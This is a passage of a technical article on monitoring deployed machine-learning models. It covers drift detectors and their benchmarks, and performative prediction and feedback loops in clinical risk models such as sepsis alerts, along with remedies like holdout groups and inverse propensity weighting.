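To show this, the researchers constructed changes that could not affect the model at all. The last layer of each network computes its outputs z from 1,024 features h as

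z = W h + b

where W is a table of weights and b a set of constants. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b equals Wh + b, so the outputs stay the same. The researchers took the direction v in which the reference features vary most and removed the part of it that affects the outputs:

δ = v − Wᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁺ W v

where ⁺ denotes a generalized inverse. The networks have 18 outputs, 7 of which are effectively unused, so the features can move in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output. The feature test raised an alarm for all six changes of this kind (three strengths on each classifier), and the output test for none.

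Real shifts are unlikely to change the features only in directions that do not affect the model's five outputs. But in the 30 altered image sets, those directions accounted for about 87% of the typical change in the features, measured by its square, so most of what the feature test responded to could not have changed the model's answers.

Badea and colleagues then checked whether either test's statistic could predict harm. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They fitted a simple regression on nine kinds of change and one classifier, then tested it on the tenth kind and the other classifier. Always predicting the average harm gave a typical error of 0.0148. A regression on the average shift in the model's probabilities cut this to 0.0068, while the feature-based signals did no better than always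 predicting the average.

The ranking reversed for other measures. For the loss in AUROC, the probability signal had 63% more error than the average-harm prediction, while the feature-based MMD had 43% less. Results for F1 scores were similar. An operator therefore has to decide which performance measure matters before choosing a monitor, and using a certificate on the error rate means choosing error rate as that measure.

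Both classifiers had AUROCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set. In a follow-up with two networks that reached 0.77, the feature test again raised an alarm for all six inert changes. The researchers also changed these networks' features by the smallest amount that would add a given constant to every output. The larger constants worsened the Brier score and triggered the output test, but the feature test did not raise an alarm for any constant. A feature monitor can therefore raise alarms about inert changes and miss harmful ones, even in the same network.

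### Detectors on streams with known changes

Researchers who study data streams usually check whether an alarm came soon after a change in the data, and seldom whether the model's accuracy fell. The first check requires knowing when the data changed, which is rare outside simulations.

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared detectors that use labels to track a model's errors with detectors that compare input distributions. They scored each detector on the share of unchanged batches it flags, how many batches pass before it flags a real change, and how often it misses the change.

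In the simulated data, the detectors still found some changes when one class was twice as common as the other, but they found none at more extreme ratios. A disease that affects 10% of patients gives a ratio of nine to one, so detectors that work on balanced test data may find nothing on many medical problems.

They also used two real streams with a known date of change. In the Australian electricity market, regions began trading wholesale power with one another on May 2, 1997, and three features that had been constant began to fluctuate. In a set of flight records, weekend flights differ from weekday flights. These dates allow a direct but crude check, because each stream has only about two batches between the reference data and the change, so a detector's false-alarm rate on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model's accuracy also might not have fallen when the data changed.

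Because few real datasets have known drift dates, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) added changes to real data in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing drift, picked a random point, and altered every case after it. They ran 50 trials for each kind of change on each of seven datasets, and ranked 14 detectors by an F1 score that rewards correct alarms and penalizes false and missed ones. The table shows the average ranks of four detectors for sudden changes, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

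| Detector | Uses true labels | Features reordered | High values of one feature removed | One class made rarer | One class relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | yes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | yes | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| STUDD | no | 6.8 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| ABCD(X) | no | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, was the best detector on every dataset when the features were reordered but nearly the worst when one class received a new label. The two-worlds proof explains the second result, because relabeling a class leaves the inputs unchanged.

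The proof doesn't explain ABCD(X)'s poor ranks in the other two columns. Removing all cases above the median of one feature changes P(X) a lot, and making a class rarer usually changes P(X) too. The data ABCD(X) received contained evidence of the shift in both cases, yet it still did badly, which suggests that the rest of the data diluted the change in one feature or class. Detectors that use labels may have the advantage here because a model's error rate is a single number that mainly reflects what matters for the task.

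Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also removes natural patterns over time, such as seasons. Their framework assumes that labels arrive immediately after each prediction, which favors SEED and STEPD over detectors designed for delayed labels.

Some engineers try to get most of the benefit of labels from far fewer of them. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) tested a detector called CDSeer at the telecommunications company Ericsson. CDSeer groups recent cases into clusters, asks experts to label a sample of at most about 1% of them, and spreads those labels to similar cases. It trains a second model on the result and raises an alarm when that model's predictions start to differ more often from the deployed model's. On Ericsson's own data, its precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 57% higher than that of an earlier method, with 99% fewer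 labels. CDSeer can detect a relabeled class if the experts label some cases from that class, because the second model then learns the new relation.

All these scores also depend on how researchers match alarms to changes. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set window after a change, as repeated if it follows a correct alarm in the same window, and as false otherwise. Suppose the data change every 10,000 cases and the window is 2,000 cases long. A detector that raises an alarm every 2,000 cases, regardless of the data, would catch every change, and a fifth of its alarms would count as correct. Scores like these therefore mean little unless they are compared with the scores of such a detector.

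### Whether better accuracy after retraining proves an alarm right

Most real streams have no record of when the data changed. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 61 publications related to detecting drift without labels after deployment. Excluding methods that need labels at any stage, among others, left 10 detectors. The survey tested seven of them on eleven real streams, leaving out three that were too slow or depended on chance. The dates of the changes were available for only one stream.

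For the others, the researchers used indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier retrained after every alarm. They recommend three detectors, depending on which measure matters to the user. One is D3, a form of classifier two-sample test on sliding windows. But they note that the accuracy measure favors detectors that raise alarms more often, and they found problems with two of the other measures.

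Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A detector compares windows of data, so what it finds depends on where the windows begin and end. Suppose the mean of a feature rises steadily from 0 to 10. A detector that splits this period in half compares averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and neither describes the data at the start or the end. Without a record of the true changes, nobody can check whether an alarm corresponds to a real change.

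They also argue that better accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that the alarm was correct, because retraining on recent data can help whether or not anything has changed. Their experiments on eleven streams support this. On the electricity data, a simple classifier that was never reset was 76.3% accurate. Resetting it after each alarm raised its accuracy to between 82.3% and 86.7%, depending on which of five detectors was used, but resetting it every 60 cases without any detector gave 86.3%. Always predicting that the last label would repeat gave 84.8%. Rising prices tend to keep rising for a while, so a model trained on recent data does well even if its alarms are meaningless.

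The timer did worse on a stream of insect data with abrupt changes, where resetting the same classifier every 60 cases gave 54.2% accuracy and the five detectors gave between 58.6% and 63.7%. This is better evidence for the detectors, but 60 cases may be too few to learn six classes. A fair test would reset the classifier as often as the detectors did, but at random times.

The argument about missing records is weaker when the operator wants to know about accuracy. It may be impossible to establish when a distribution changed, but labels for a random sample of a batch show whether the model's error in that batch exceeds the certified figure. The operator still has to choose the period the guarantee covers, because average accuracy depends on it. If accuracy is 90% in the first half of a month and 80% in the second, the monthly average is 85%.

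Gower-Winter and colleagues found that a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) retrained at regular intervals on all past data often did better than models that relied on drift detectors. They ask what purpose a detector serves in that case. But their models received the correct label soon after each prediction, and the hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis. Retraining also produces a new model, which the old certificate does not cover. A hospital that retrained every month would need another 10,000 labeled cases each time to certify the new model as tightly as before, while one that keeps its model fixed can use far fewer labels to check it after alarms and at random times in between.

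## When the model's own predictions change the outcomes

Retraining on recent data carries another risk if staff act on the model's predictions, because the new data then include the effects of their actions. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model flags 1,000 patients, each with a 40% risk. Staff treat all of them early, which halves the risk, so 200 develop sepsis instead of 400.

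The flagged patients are the same kind of people as before, so P(X) has not changed. But 20% of such patients now develop sepsis instead of 40%, so P(Y|X) has changed. This is performative drift, a change that a deployed model causes through its own predictions. In this case it is also pure concept drift, so by the two-worlds proof no monitor of the inputs can detect it.

Labels do reveal the change, but they make a useful model look faulty, because it predicted 400 cases and only 200 occurred. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

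If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will learn that such patients have a 20% risk. Suppose staff receive an alert only when the predicted risk is at least 30%. The alerts for these patients then stop, nobody treats them early, and 400 of the next 1,000 fall ill. Retraining on those records brings the estimate back to 40%, the alerts resume, and the cycle repeats. Each version of the model fits its training data but is wrong for the period in which the hospital uses it.

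### Performative prediction and its stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this kind of dependence with a function D. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people make decisions using that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

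PR(θ) = average loss of model θ over D(θ)

If the hospital collected its reference data before doctors could see the predictions, the certificate is based on how the hospital ran without the model, and its premise may fail on the first day doctors use the model.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining on that data then returns the same model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) describes a stable model as one that "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to". The sepsis model has no stable estimate, because any estimate of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%, and any lower estimate leads to a rate of 40%.

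Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl) and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The alert threshold violates this last condition, because raising the estimate from 29% to 31% changes the actual risk by 20 points.

If staff respond more gradually and treat a share of the flagged patients equal to the predicted risk p, the average risk is 0.40 − 0.20p. Successive rounds of retraining give estimates of 40%, 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, settling at one third. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but staff treat only a third of the patients, and 333 in every 1,000 fall ill instead of the 200 who would if everyone were treated. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make the same objection with a patient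 whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A stable score might be 30%, which would prompt a milder treatment than the patient needs.

The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest performative risk, and it can differ from the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as an example. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the coin. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, θ is 0.222 for the stable model and 0.25 for the optimal one. When X is 1, the optimal model predicts 75% although the actual probability is 72.5%. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's because its higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and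 a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

The same incentive would be dangerous in a hospital. If the loss measures only prediction error, a model can do well by making patients' outcomes more predictable, even if those outcomes are bad.

### When acting on a forecast makes it true

A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it prevents the predicted outcome, as in the sepsis example, and self-fulfilling when acting on it makes that outcome more likely. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges high interest to applicants with an elevated risk of default. The high interest makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further.

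*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example of this problem. A medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withdraws treatment from the patients radiotherapy was helping.

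Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumors, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. Another 100 have slow-growing tumors, and 70 of them survive either way. A model that predicts survival for slow-growing tumors and death for fast-growing ones is right about 130 of the 200 patients while everyone receives radiotherapy. If the center then withholds radiotherapy from the patients predicted to die, 20 more of them die and the model is right about 150. Its accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, and its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75. A monitor that tracked errors with true labels would show an improvement.

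Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. They assume that patients fall into two groups, that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the patient mix stays the same. The table gives their result for cases where the model changes outcomes.

| The model directs treatment to | Before the model, the hospital treated | If AUROC rises, the model is | If AUROC falls, the model is |
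|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The sepsis alert belongs in the first row of the table, where a falling AUROC is a good sign, and the radiotherapy model belongs in the last. In the simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. The table is hard to apply to a real hospital because doctors were usually already treating some of the patients before the model was introduced.

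### Feedback loops in simulated hospitals

Two simulations with real patient records measured what happens when developers retrain a model on outcomes it has influenced. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop using 31,269 intensive-care stays in which about 10% of patients died. They assumed that a doctor who trusts a wrong prediction of death switches the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies. In each such case, they changed the recorded outcome from survival to death and then retrained the model.

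A logistic regression model was set to give false warnings for 20% of the patients who survived. With retraining, its AUROC on untouched test cases barely changed, but its false warning rate kept climbing. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, while the altered records moved the boundary between predicted survival and predicted death towards healthier patients.

A random forest trained on the 1996–1997 data and never updated did worse than one updated on accurate records, but better than one updated on the altered records. Doctors who sometimes overruled the model slowed the damage from the altered records. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because every false warning that doctors trusted led to a death.

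Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated models whose warnings save lives, using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, they divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. When a correct warning led to successful treatment in the simulation, they changed the recorded death to survival. They then retrained the model and reset its threshold so that it caught 90% of deaths.

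Even when only 5% of the correct warnings saved a life, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. The share of survivors who received a false warning rose from 56% to 73% (specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27). The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the sepsis example.

Successful treatment may explain only part of this loss. The simulation also turned 1% of the correctly predicted survivors into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of a low score. Catching these deaths requires a lower threshold, which produces more false warnings.

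One model can also distort another model's training data. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicted kidney injury, which can lead to death, and trained a new model to predict death. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the new model's training data, and the new model's specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), models in the published version of the study lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, and 8% to 15% after another model had been in use.

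The researchers tried adding a feature that marked patients whose care an earlier prediction had changed, and they also tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither fix fully restored specificity in the retraining experiment. Both also require a record of which predictions staff acted on. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems start keeping one promptly.

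The problem also arises outside simulations. Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that while the developers were preparing version 4, general practitioners could see the version 3 scores and might act on them.

### Why labels no longer settle the matter

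A label normally shows whether a prediction was right. The sepsis model predicts what will happen if staff do nothing special, but the label records what happened after they treated the patient. Two explanations fit the 200 cases among 1,000 treated patients equally well:

- The risk without treatment is still 40%, and treatment halves it. The model is accurate and prevents 200 cases.
- The risk without treatment has fallen to 20%, and treatment does nothing. The model predicts twice as many cases as would occur, and staff are treating 1,000 patients for no benefit.

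The inputs, predictions, treatments and labels are the same in both cases. More labels from treated patients would make the 20% figure more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

The earlier method of tracking a model's error as labels arrive is still valid here, because its guarantee holds under any change in the data. But it tracks the error under current care, so a correct alarm could lead the hospital to withdraw a model that is preventing 200 cases.

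Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data and the hospital then uses it to decide whom to treat. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the hospital changed treatment only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference, so using the model to guide treatment improved no one's outcome. For a sepsis model that remained calibrated, 40% of the treated patients would still have fallen ill.

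Treatment also distorts the measures that hospitals commonly use. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments mainly for high-risk patients, fewer of those patients return, and the model's positive predictions look less accurate than they are. The patients without follow-up are mostly low-risk, so the model's negative predictions look more accurate than they are.

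A label can depend on what staff do. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers 145,885 emergency visits in 2023, a patient counted as having sepsis only if organ function had worsened and staff had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore create the label that makes the alert look correct. The effect was probably limited in that study, because the median alert came no earlier than the sepsis itself. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* raises the same concern, because one comparison used orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures as signs that clinicians had recognized sepsis. If clinicians can see the score, it can affect those orders.

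Some decisions prevent the label from existing, as when a lender rejects an applicant and so never sees whether they would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) argues that decision-makers will often lack samples from the full distribution their model produces.

### Withholding alerts from a random group

The most direct remedy is to find out what happens without the model. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the model, and the hospital uses their outcomes to update it. Patients who had a score but received no treatment are not a substitute, since doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

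In the sepsis example, a hospital must withhold alerts for about 140 flagged patients to detect a fall in the untreated risk from 40% to 30% with 80% power at the 5% level. If the risk is still 40%, about 28 of them will develop sepsis that early treatment would have prevented. This harms identifiable patients, but the retraining cycle described above causes 200 extra cases for every 1,000 patients whenever the alerts stop.

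Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because a holdout set confines the harm to its members, while an inaccurate score affects everyone. The set must be large enough to produce a good update, but no larger. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population 1,000 times as large has about 100 times the total harm. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can make less likely. Women in the holdout set would receive standard care without the score, and some who would have benefited from aspirin would not get it.

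Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomization, because doctors may stop trusting a system that treats two similar patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest randomizing the caregivers instead, giving only some of them access to the model and comparing average outcomes between the two groups' patients. This shows whether using the model helps patients, which accuracy figures can't show, but not whether its predictions are accurate.

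A hospital may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that can run before anyone trains a model. The researchers assign each case a prediction by coin flip, wait for the outcomes and compare the two groups with a chi-squared test. If the outcome rates are α₀ and α₁, the number of cases required in each group at the 5% level is

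N = 3.84 × [ 2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)² ] / [ 2(α₀ − α₁)² ]

For rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40, but with that many cases the test detects the effect only about half the time, because the formula makes the typical test statistic equal to the threshold. For 80% power, each group needs about 82 cases. For rates of 40% and 38%, the formula gives an N of about 4,600. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

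The test assumes that predictions have the same effect on every kind of case. If alerts helped some patients and harmed as many others, the average outcomes would match and the test would detect no effect. It also requires people to act on random predictions, which is hard to justify when the treatment is known to work.

### Adjusting for treatment

Hospitals can avoid randomization if some flagged patients go untreated. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients have a fever and a 60% risk without treatment, and the other half have no fever and a 20% risk. The average risk is then 40%. Staff treat 90% of the patients with a fever and 50% of the others. Of the 300 untreated patients, 80 fall ill. That is 27% rather than 40%, because most untreated patients had no fever.

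Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each untreated case by the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. The 30 cases among untreated patients with a fever count as 30/0.1 = 300, and the 50 cases among those without a fever count as 50/0.5 = 100. The total of 400 gives the correct risk of 40%.

The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors left patients untreated because they looked well, and nobody recorded that, the estimate will be too low. The method also assumes that some patients of every kind go untreated. Feng and colleagues note that a more accurate algorithm makes this second assumption more likely to fail. If staff come to treat every flagged patient with a fever, weighting cannot replace the missing outcomes for such patients without treatment.

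Feng and colleagues also describe a method that needs no weights. The model predicts two risks for each patient, one with treatment and one without, and the monitor compares each observed outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received. The sepsis model would predict 40% without treatment and 20% with it, so 200 cases among 1,000 treated patients would no longer count as an error. The method still assumes that the records explain who received treatment. If treatment had stopped working and the untreated risk had fallen to 20%, the monitor could detect the change only from the outcomes of untreated patients.

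The team compared six such methods and a naive monitor that ignored treatment. They simulated 12 settings in which the relation between patients and outcomes changed after 500 of 4,000 patients, and set the false-alarm rate at 10%. The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because the model's positive predictions began to look worse as soon as it was deployed, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, checking predictions by treatment was consistently the most powerful. Randomizing treatment sped up detection only when the change concerned the treatment that clinicians rarely chose.

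*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) tested monitors for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. Two monitors that began in December 2019 raised alarms in late 2020. The paper concludes that a hospital using such a model would need a dedicated team to investigate the cause of an alarm.

Adjustment can also prevent the cycle of retraining. If the hospital always estimates the risk patients would face without the model, successful treatment no longer lowers the estimate, so the sepsis model would keep predicting 40% and staff would keep treating the patients. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, under certain causal assumptions, such a predictor is performatively stable, although it does not minimize the performative risk.

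The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | What the hospital learns | What must hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random group without scores | Risk without the model | Staff do not use the score for this group | Some patients miss a useful treatment |
| Random group of caregivers with the model | Whether the model helps patients | The two groups of caregivers are comparable | A separate trial that does not measure accuracy |
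| Inverse propensity weighting | Risk without treatment | Records explain treatment choices, and some patients of every kind go untreated | Estimates vary widely when few go untreated |
| Checking predictions by treatment | Whether predictions fit each treatment group | Records explain treatment choices | Little power for a treatment that staff rarely choose |

### When people adapt their inputs

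People who know how a model works may change their data to get a better result. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is a special case of performative prediction. Unlike in the sepsis example, the change appears in the inputs.

Suppose a bank's model favors applicants with more than $1,000 in savings. Applicants learn this, and 10% of them borrow money from relatives for a few days to get above that amount. The share above $1,000 rises from 50% to 60%. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, a KS test on savings would probably detect the change before the first bank loan was due.

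The alarm does not show whether the applicants have become safer borrowers. The distribution of savings would look the same if they had saved the money themselves, in which case their risk might have fallen. The bank still needs repayment records to tell the two cases apart. The shift in savings would also be hard to detect if only a few applicants moved money.
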